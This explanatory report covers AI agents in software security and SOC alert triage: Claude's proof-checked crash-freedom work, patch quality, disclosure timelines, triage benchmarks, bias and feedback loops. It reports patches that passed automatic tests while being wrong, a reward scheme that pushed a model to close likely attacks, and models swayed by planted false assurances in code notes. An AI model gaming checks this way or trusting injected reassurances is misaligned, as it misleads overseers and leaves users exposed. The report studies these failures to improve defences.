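The project started from existing fuzzing tests. A fuzzing test can try millions of inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash. The team turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program would finish normally on every input up to a set size, which Claude then had to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and inputs of less than 64 megabytes.

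The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test. If Claude had got each line right 99.99% of the time and nothing had checked the result, the chance of a flawless proof of that length would be practically zero. But a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Before the project, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense and the agent has to try again.

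Writing the proofs also exposed bugs, since nobody can prove that a faulty program is safe. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports bugs that had gone undetected for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs.

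The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the parts of each library that the tests reach, and only code compiled for a simplified model of RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use. It does not cover logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules without crashing, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoices. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such flaws rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Most of these bugs have no equivalent of the proof checker, so somebody has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

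#### When the check misses errors

Most security work has weaker checks than a proof. For each planted flaw, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code an input that triggered it and the resulting crash report, then asked for patches. For 53 flaws, it produced a patch that passed every automatic test, meaning the program still built, the input no longer crashed it, and its normal functions seemed to work. Experts who read the patches found that those for 20 of the 53 flaws (38%) were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Others prevented the crash but changed what the program did.

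Retrying until a patch passes the tests makes a passing patch more likely, but doesn't make that patch more likely to be right. Suppose half of an agent's patches are right, and the tests accept all the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 77% of passing patches are right, however many times the agent tries. A better check would raise that figure. In the final, the two highest-scoring systems got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several triggering inputs, run more fuzzing afterwards or use a model to review the result.

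An undetected error early in a task can do more harm than the formula implies. Under the formula, a task fails after one wrong step, and the result is the same 60% whether the agent then stops or carries on. Suppose the agent investigating the payroll alert searches for the wrong employee's logins at the first step. Its later searches may all return accurate records about the wrong person. By the fifth step it has a consistent case for locking an innocent colleague's account, while the thief is still reading the payroll clerk's email.

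Vinay describes how such errors grow. A wrong hypothesis leads to a poor search, the results mislead the agent further, and it becomes more committed to the original mistake. A second agent can help by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but it can also approve the first agent's error and pass it on with more apparent authority. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors independently will both miss only 1%, but if they run on the same model and read the same mistaken search results, they may miss nearly the same 10%. A checker that looks up the employee's name again in the original alert is more useful than one that rereads the case file.

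### Where the bottleneck moves

When agents do the searching, people spend their time checking what the agents find. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, generating the Claude Code patches cost about $120 in model fees, while checking them took a person-week of expert work.

Project Glasswing ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and KIberblick reports that Anthropic has confirmed vulnerabilities it has not had the capacity to pass on. One response, described in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), is a service launched in October 2026 that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in. It has sent nearly 5,000 reports. The service moves reports from Anthropic's queue to the queues of maintainers who chose to receive them.

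In May 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five "confirmed" findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity vulnerability. VulnCheck reports that of 34 later reports, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick could not see the Stenberg post that is the source of those later numbers. Developers have tested curl unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get more out of such reports. The severity ratings seem to be a wider problem. In one analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

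More checking before findings are reported appears to help. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search in which every finding gets a second check and reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the results are self-reported, but the approach is consistent with the rest of the evidence. This checking is also slow, which is why Anthropic has a queue.

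Once a finding has been checked, the flaw must be repaired, and repair depends partly on who owns the software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes the company's work on its own systems. That total is far higher than the 629 patched open-source findings, though an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability. A company can assign staff to its own problems and install the repairs itself, but when it reports a flaw in someone else's software, it has to wait for maintainers who may be volunteers. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts see repair as the real bottleneck. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that identifying vulnerabilities does not by itself strengthen security.

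People who find a flaw usually give the maintainers time to repair it before publishing the details. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cuts that period from 90 days to 30 for high and critical vulnerabilities and to 45 for all others. The 30-day deadline starts in January 2027. The reason, Zorz (2026) explains in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, is that AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw in the meantime. That is a sensible reason to hurry, but a shorter deadline does not give overloaded maintainers more time to work on repairs.

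Attackers can learn from a published patch what was wrong with the old version, which many computers will still be running. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn such public clues into working attacks, which leaves less time between disclosure and exploitation. An agent may write a patch in 45 minutes, but each organisation that uses the software still has to test and install it, perhaps on a payroll server that it cannot restart until after payday.

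## How well agents decide which alerts are real attacks

An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but no comparable test shows whether an unusual login came from an attacker with stolen credentials or an employee on holiday. To measure how often agents triage alerts correctly, researchers need alerts whose causes they already know. They usually produce these by staging attacks on a test network and recording what happens.

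Tsegai and colleagues used recordings of this kind for ALERT-BENCH, their test environment with a working SIEM. They replayed four days of logs that included a multi-stage attack, then sampled 1,247 alerts. The attack caused 225 of them, and the other 1,022 came from harmless activity, mostly email logins and ordinary network traffic.

### Five ways of organising an agent

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, using the same tools and model for each. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

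| Approach | Procedure | Maximum tool calls | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and decides in one pass | 3 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 5 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs the ReAct loop three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 7 | 51.1% |
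| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises its decision | 10 | 70.2% |

(The paper's totals imply the figures for ReAct and Self-Refine.)

Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest, missed the fewest, at 91. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed 158.

GPT-4.1 could recognise most of these attacks, since 199 of the 225 alerts were caught by at least one of the five approaches. Much therefore depended on how the agent investigated, and three problems recur in the investigation transcripts.

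### Why the agents missed attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence of safety. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty search doesn't rule out an attack. On the payroll alert, an agent that searched only between 02:40 and 02:50 would miss the forwarding rule that the thief set up at 02:51.

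Closing alerts when an investigation finds no records looks reasonable in the overall figures because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts, about a third of all the missed attacks. This is a correlation, and some attacks may be harder to recognise because they leave fewer traces.

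Self-review also broke more correct decisions than it repaired wrong ones. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions in its review stage, repairing 16 errors and breaking 79 correct decisions. Chain-of-Verification repaired 25 and broke 132. Self-Refine mostly erred by flagging harmless alerts as attacks, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly erred by reversing correct escalations, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had only reread the same evidence, without retrieving any new records.

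The agents did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A careful investigator would, because a wrong dismissal may never be discovered. The agents made roughly the same number of tool calls either way, and with four of the five approaches, they had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated it.

### How AIDA separates investigator, challenger and judge

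Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to address these problems. It divides the work among three agents, each with its own context.

1. **The investigator** reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a shared record that later steps can extend but not alter. The record distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
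2. The investigator commits to a proposed decision and cites the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it has to decide on what it has.
3. **The challenger** receives the alert, the proposal and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the proposal and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. **The judge** weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides, or names what is missing and sends the case back for another round. In the third round it has to decide.

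The judge escalates an alert only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It dismisses an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing the alert.

In one case, a user logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes. The investigator proposed escalating the alert because the logins looked like the work of a script. The challenger noted that no login had failed, that all came from one internal address, and that an email program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The judge correctly closed the alert.

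On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. Its precision was 94.8%. The paper's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.948 × 0.969 / (0.948 + 0.969) = 0.958

The best of the five earlier approaches scored 0.744. AIDA took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert.

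### Where the improvement came from

The challenger and the judge reduced false alarms but caught no attacks that the investigator had missed. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate, which cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The investigator had already caught all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA escalated. No case went to a second round, so the option of asking for more evidence did not affect the main result.

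A smaller experiment, with 300 alerts, gave results in the same direction. The investigator alone and the full system each caught 50 of the 54 attack-related alerts, but the investigator alone raised five false alarms and the full system raised one. Their F1 scores were 0.917 and 0.952, respectively, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of this size.

The investigator is a looping agent much like ReAct, so its instructions probably account for a good part of the improvement. Those instructions are to treat dismissal as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones return little. A SOC that copied only this part of the design might get most of the benefit while processing less than a fifth as much text per alert.

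The instructions also include advice that a scanning alert may be the only evidence, so a lack of related events does not make it harmless. This advice suited the test unusually well because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from early web scanning, in which an attacker's software requests large numbers of web addresses to find hidden pages and known weaknesses. AIDA caught 217 of these, but only one of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. The high score therefore almost entirely reflects how well AIDA recognized web scanning, and five alerts are too few to support a conclusion about the other stages.

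A more basic weakness of the sample is that two detection rules, both for failed web requests, produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have scored 0.989, higher than AIDA. Nobody could have written that playbook without seeing the answers, and at another company the same rules might constantly flag harmless broken links. Still, an agent could score well on this sample without having to distinguish an attack from harmless activity that triggers the same rule.

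### Results beyond the original alerts

The researchers designed AIDA around failures they had observed on the same 1,247 alerts, so its score on them could overstate how well it performs. To limit this, they tuned and finalized AIDA's instructions before the evaluation using 170 separate alerts, but those came from the same four days as the 1,247.

A better test ran AIDA, unchanged, on a second recorded attack. Of the 337 alerts in this sample, 20 were attack-related. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.927. This is encouraging because attack-related alerts were rarer than in the first test and the intruder went on to crack passwords and steal data. But catching 19 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 76% to 99%, and the paper does not report how many of the 20 alerts came from the later stages. The recording also comes from the same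 family of datasets as the first.

Agents that check each other can still make the same error, as they did in the one miss. The investigator searched for a web address that the attacker's software had requested only once while sweeping many addresses. The search returned only the original alert, and the investigator, challenger and judge all accepted this incomplete evidence.

How well the design works also depends heavily on the model. On the 300-alert sample, the small open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score of 0.952, but the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.656 and Llama 3.1 8B only 0.098.

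### What happens when attacks are rare

Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in the main test. The share is far smaller in most security operations centers, so an agent has the same base-rate problem as a detection rule. Even with a low false-positive rate, most of the alerts it labels as attacks can be false alarms.

AIDA's reported scores imply that it escalated 230 alerts, of which 218 were attack-related. The other 12 were false alarms among 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, ten of them from real attacks, and AIDA performs exactly as well as it did in the test:

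- **Attacks caught:** 10 × 218/225 = 9.7
- **False alarms:** 9,990 × 12/1,022 = 117
- **Precision:** 9.7 / (9.7 + 117) = 0.08

The agent catches nearly all the attacks, but only about 8% of its escalations are real. In general, if a share *b* of alerts are real attacks, and an agent has recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With ten attacks among 10,000 alerts, the F1 score drops from 0.958 to about 0.14, although the agent's error rates are unchanged. F1 scores from tests with different shares of attacks are therefore not comparable.

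The agent in this example would still be very useful for triage, because analysts would have about 127 alerts to read instead of 10,000. A team of seven could spend nearly half an hour on each in one eight-hour shift, and the agent would cost about $1,100. The same performance would be much less acceptable if the agent could disable accounts by itself, because it might lock out 12 innocent users for every intruder it stopped.

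These numbers are rough because they rest on only 12 errors. The number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 200. The share of real attacks could also be lower. If it were 0.01%, as Yang and colleagues found at the supercomputing centre, fewer than 1% of AIDA's escalations would concern a successful attack.

### Tests on real SOC records and newer models

In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested their system on records from working SOCs. The system also divides triage among several agents, and it has separate checks for each kind of alert. For the payroll alert, one check would be whether two logins were more than 500 miles apart and too close together in time for the journey. If any check calls for action, the system escalates the alert.

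CORTEX scored an F1 of 0.78 on alerts that needed action, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took 152 seconds per alert, while the single agent took 45. This evidence is valuable because it comes from real records, but the results omit the most important number, the share of attacks that CORTEX missed. The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2%, against 24.9% for the single agent. Its definition is confusing because it refers to alerts that the system wrongly judged to need no action, which would normally count as false negatives. If the figure means the share of harmless alerts that CORTEX escalated, the SOC with 10,000 alerts would get about 1,400 false alarms. Several authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

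Newer models might miss fewer attacks than GPT-4.1 did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models and found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did much better than earlier ones, especially on complex investigations. However, its triage test supplies the relevant evidence file with each alert. The agents in ALERT-BENCH failed largely because they didn't find the evidence, so the newer models' gains on the easier task may not carry over to alerts where agents must find it themselves.

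*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current model. Canale tested Gemini 4 in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, with legitimate but unusual events such as a product launch and a reorganisation. Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack (36%). When it worked as an agent with tools, it closed 18 of 46 such alerts (39%) and let through 9.3 false alarms a day.

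An attack can raise several alerts, so closing one does not always hide the attack. Canale therefore also counted attacks that had no alert left after triage. Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found when it worked without tools, and for nine when it had tools. This is limited evidence because it comes from a single researcher's simulation, and the numbers are not directly comparable with those for GPT-4.1. Still, they suggest that a stronger model alone will not solve the problem of missed attacks.

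Limiting which alerts the model could close worked better. In Canale's full system, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close another alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence. The system also had better detection before alerts reached the model. Over three simulations, the system detected 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 kept none of the remaining 25 from analysts, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it kept four of 23 attacks from analysts.

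### Too much suspicion, and searching without an alert

Models can also mistake harmless activity for attacks. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models blocks of log lines to read without tools. In the triage task based on a large public dataset, every model flagged all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of 145 harmless blocks (8%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%). The models' explanations suggest that they flagged harmless blocks because of unusual names and large volumes of activity.

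Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect catch rate is little evidence that it can recognize attacks, because the test counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any block in it. A model that flagged 80% of blocks at random would catch an attack spread over three blocks 99% of the time.

Whether a model is too trusting or too suspicious seems to depend partly on the task. Anand and colleagues showed the models the attack and asked for a verdict. In ALERT-BENCH, agents had to search for evidence, and one that searched badly might see nothing suspicious beyond the original alert.

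Agents do much worse when they have no alert to start from. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of them on average. According to Security Today (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they thought they had finished, an error similar to closing an alert because a search found nothing. Kumar is chief executive of Simbian, a security company with a commercial interest in showing that models are not enough on their own (MSSP Alert, *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models*). The benchmark also predates the strongest current models. It still shows why triage results are a poor guide to how well agents hunt for attacks that raised no alert.

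### What the benchmarks leave out

Some tests are too small to be good evidence. Lazer and colleagues report perfect precision and recall for a triage agent on six invented alerts. The simple rules they compared it with had a recall of 75%, so the agent did better on only one alert.

Larger tests still omit much of what analysts know about their own organisation. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou describe how two researchers worked as junior analysts in a university SOC, where staff relied on unwritten operational knowledge. The researchers also tried an agent on eight real cases and reviewed each of its reports. Total working time fell from 105 to 68 minutes, but eight cases are far too few to estimate how often the agent would miss an attack.

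ALERT-BENCH gives agents no travel records, job roles or lists of approved maintenance. Three of its attack alerts came from log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. A person who knew that no maintenance was due that day might have caught them. Deployed agents may have access to such records, so the benchmark could understate what they can do if the records are up to date.

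Agents can also miss types of attack that were absent from their training. Canale trained a small model for triage and left out ten types of attack. The model wrongly closed 11% of alerts from familiar types and 36% from unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, then raised the error rate on unfamiliar types to between 43% and 86% in six attempts.

Canale suspects that the reward was the cause. The model gained one point for closing a harmless alert and lost one for closing an attack. It gained half a point for escalating an attack and nothing for escalating a harmless alert. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert scores 1 − 2*p* on average and escalating it scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, although few security teams would knowingly close an alert with a 35% chance of being an attack.

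Real attackers also change their methods when defenders change theirs. Anand and colleagues say that their benchmark includes no attempts to evade language models, and ALERT-BENCH replays attacks recorded before the agents it tests existed. Canale did test attackers who adapt what they write into the logs, which a later section covers.

Tsegai and colleagues also did not ask human analysts to triage the same alerts, so nobody knows whether a 3.1% miss rate is better or worse than a person's. A company would struggle to measure its own agent's miss rate by spot checks. If the agent missed four of the ten attacks among 10,000 alerts, a random check of 300 closed alerts would have only about a one-in-nine chance of finding any of them. The company could learn more by staging attacks on its own network and counting how many of the resulting alerts the agent closes.

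## Bias from training data and how automatic action can amplify it

An agent's errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. If an agent misses 3% of attacks and the misses are scattered, knowing that rate helps an attacker little, but if the misses all involve one office or one type of attack, the attacker can exploit that gap to get in.

Bias is a tendency to err repeatedly in the same direction, but people use the word in several ways. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners about language models. They gave the practitioners a definition that combines causes and effects, describing bias as systematic biases in training data or outputs that may lead to unfair decisions.

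A system's training examples may not resemble the cases it later handles, and their labels may be wrong or out of date. Both are faults in the data. The system may also make more errors about some groups of people than about others, or accept some kinds of evidence too readily. These are patterns of behaviour that may have causes other than faulty data.

### Unrepresentative examples

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem.

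Android malware detectors can pick up bias from their training data. Researchers often take their examples from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. A detector can therefore score well by learning which store an app came from.

Arp and colleagues trained two detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google Play. The recall of one detector, Drebin, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the share of malware it missed more than quadrupled. The other detector's recall fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the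 web address play.google.com.

Arp and colleagues describe how training data could bias a detector in network security. If most of the attacks in the training set come from one region, the detector may learn that region's internet addresses instead of the signs of an attack. If a company had an office there, the detector would then flag its staff because of where they work.

### Wrong and outdated labels

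CICIDS2017 is a widely used dataset of 2.8 million network traffic records, created by staging attacks on a test network. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the dataset's labels depended only on addresses and times. Any connection between an attacker's computer and a victim's during the attack period counted as an attack, even if the attacker sent nothing. Most of the records labelled as password guessing or script injection against websites contained no data from the attacker.

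The software that prepared the records also cut connections off too early. The leftover fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset, and each had the same label as the connection it came from. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original records.

Detectors scored higher on the corrected data, but such errors can still make comparisons between detectors unreliable. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found more errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, and concluded that the errors cast doubt on the findings of numerous publications. The problem probably affects other datasets too, since *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes labelling by time and address as common practice. According to *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, practitioners often assume labels are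 correct and rarely verify them.

CICIDS2017 remains one of the most used benchmarks, according to *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026). That study started from the corrected version and removed duplicates and records with conflicting labels. Only 104 of the remaining 1.7 million records were web attacks, which left 32 for testing.

Labels can also go out of date. Researchers often label malware using VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many virus scanners. Arp and colleagues point out that these verdicts are not always consistent and the labels may change over time. A file that every scanner passes today may be recognized as malware a month later. Researchers can wait for the verdicts to settle, but then their detector learns from older attacks.

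These studies concern detectors and provide little evidence about the language models inside agents. A biased detector still affects an agent, because it determines which alerts the agent receives. An attacker may also corrupt training data on purpose, a risk that a later section covers.

### Unequal errors between groups

Internet providers with too few IP addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. This is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. Many security rules still treat each address as one user.

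*One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, measured the result at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet by Cloudflare's scores, an average of 7% of requests from shared addresses came from bots, compared with 13.1% of requests from other addresses.

The likely cause is that rules written for one user are triggered by the combined traffic of many. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's own machine-learning bot detection was resilient to this bias, so the case is evidence of regional disadvantage but not of bias from training data. The comparison is between addresses, so it does not show what share of innocent people is affected. An agent could still reproduce the disadvantage if it treated past blocks of an address as evidence against its current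 users.

The closest evidence on language models comes from outside cybersecurity. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how 11 models prioritised emergency calls when details of a person's religious appearance, gender or race changed. Across 19,800 classifications, six of the 15 scenarios, all describing violence in progress, produced almost no difference in any model. The bias came from the other nine and was concentrated in those without signs of a threat.

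Many security alerts are ambiguous in the same way. If the pattern carries over, an employee's name or country would have little effect on an agent's decision once it had found the thief's forwarding rule, but could have a large effect when the only evidence was an unusual login.

A company's overall error rate can hide the problem too. Suppose an agent escalates 1% of 900 harmless alerts about office staff and 5% of 100 harmless alerts about staff who travel. The overall false-positive rate is 1.4%, which looks fine unless someone calculates the rate for each group.

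### Too much trust in reassuring evidence

In ALERT-BENCH, agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign of safety. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied a similar habit in more controlled conditions. They asked language models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability and varied the notes that came with the code.

The study covers 916 pairs of functions (short sections of a program), 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 audits. Each pair consists of a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after its repair. Liu and Gao wrote software that lists the risky operations in a function, the checks that protect them and the checks that seem to be missing. They then created two kinds of false note:

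- A **false assurance** claimed that a vulnerable function contained the missing check. One such note cited a check on line 12, although line 12 only returned an error code.
- A **false alarm** claimed that a repaired function still lacked protection.

False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The model deepseek-chat, for example, recognised 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. They even helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of 67 repaired functions, up from 67%, apparently because it looked for the check that was supposedly missing and found it in the code.

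Accuracy is an imperfect measure of this habit, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move when it reads a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

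Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry would be zero if models followed both kinds of note equally. Liu and Gao developed the measure on four configurations and then tested it on seven new models. On average, false assurances moved the new models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24.

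Some models seem to check alarms more often than assurances. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually recognise a false assurance when it checked. In contrast, qwen-plus disputed false assurances somewhat more often than false alarms.

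Rewording the notes did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the functions that Liu and Gao used to choose the wording. On new functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Separate verification worked better, though the results varied by model. The model first checked every claim against the code, then audited the function with the surviving notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant.

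Liu and Gao trained no models and did not trace the habit to training data, leaving its cause open. One possibility is that models trained to agree with users readily accept statements that reduce their work. Another is that a prompt about security makes alarms stand out.

The experiment also used isolated functions, not agents investigating alerts. If agents do share the tendency, an outdated travel record that places the payroll clerk in Lisbon could be more dangerous than a false warning about the clerk's laptop, because the agent would be less likely to check the travel record.

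### How a bias could grow

The argument that automation amplifies bias has four premises:

1. The model has a bias.
2. The agent applies it to every case.
3. The agent's actions shape the records on which later decisions depend.
4. Nobody corrects the bias or the records.

The evidence above makes it likely that many models have some bias. An agent that handles every alert applies its bias to all of them, whereas analysts with different habits may partly cancel out each other's errors. This spreads the bias over more cases, but the bias itself grows only if earlier decisions influence later ones without correction.

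The model of this feedback loop comes from research on predictive policing, in which software uses crime records to decide where to send officers. Police discover crimes where they patrol, and the new records lead the software to send them back. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2016 simulation of such a system by Lum and Isaac, which used data from Oakland, California. The simulated system kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true crime rate.

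#### A worked example

Suppose a SOC can investigate 1,000 alerts a week. Group A is staff who log in from abroad, and group B is staff who work in the office. Each group triggers 1,000 alerts a week, 1% of which come from real attacks. The agent rates foreign logins as more suspicious, so it investigates 800 alerts from group A and 200 from group B. If every investigation of a real attack identifies it, the agent finds eight attacks in group A and two in group B.

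The next week depends on how the agent uses those results.

| | Allocate by past finds | Send everything to the group with more finds |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 investigations, A and B | 800 and 200 | 800 and 200 |
| Week 1 finds | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Week 2 investigations | 800 and 200 | 1,000 and 0 |
| Week 2 finds | 8 and 2 | 10 and 0 |
| Group A's share of all finds so far | 80% | 90% |

Allocating investigations according to past finds preserves the imbalance, and sending them all to the group with the most finds amplifies it. The agent finds ten attacks a week under both policies, so a manager who looks only at the total will see nothing wrong. But under the second policy, all ten weekly attacks on office staff go uninvestigated.

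#### Why small differences can run away

The table leaves out chance. Ensign and colleagues include it by representing past discoveries of crime as coloured balls in an urn. The colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the next officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers a crime.

When two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of visits to each is random, and its distribution depends on the starting number of balls for each area. If the SOC in the example started with eight balls for group A and two for group B, group A's long-run share would average 80%, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and the agent would never learn that the groups were equally risky.

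When the rates differ even slightly, allocating by past finds also amplifies the imbalance. If areas A and B have *n*ᴀ and *n*ʙ balls and crime rates λᴀ and λʙ, the probability that the next find comes from B is

*n*ʙλʙ / (*n*ᴀλᴀ + *n*ʙλʙ)

Suppose the areas start with equal numbers of balls and the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. There is then a 52.4% chance that the next find will be in B, which tends to increase B's share of later visits. The advantage compounds, and in the long run B gets all the visits despite having only slightly more crime.

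Crime reports from residents weaken the loop in this model but do not eliminate it. A SOC gets similar outside information when an employee reports a strange email or a missing salary payment.

Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting for this by giving each discovery less weight the more often officers visit the area. In the SOC example, dividing each group's finds by its share of investigations gives 8/0.8 = 10 for group A and 2/0.2 = 10 for group B, which correctly shows that the groups are equally risky. This only works if both groups get some investigations, so a SOC would need to keep checking a random sample of alerts from each.

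### When the agent's actions become evidence

The correction assumes that every recorded incident is a real attack. This may be false if an agent can lock accounts. Suppose the agent locks the account in 5% of the harmless cases it investigates in group A and 1% in group B, and the company records every locked account as an incident.

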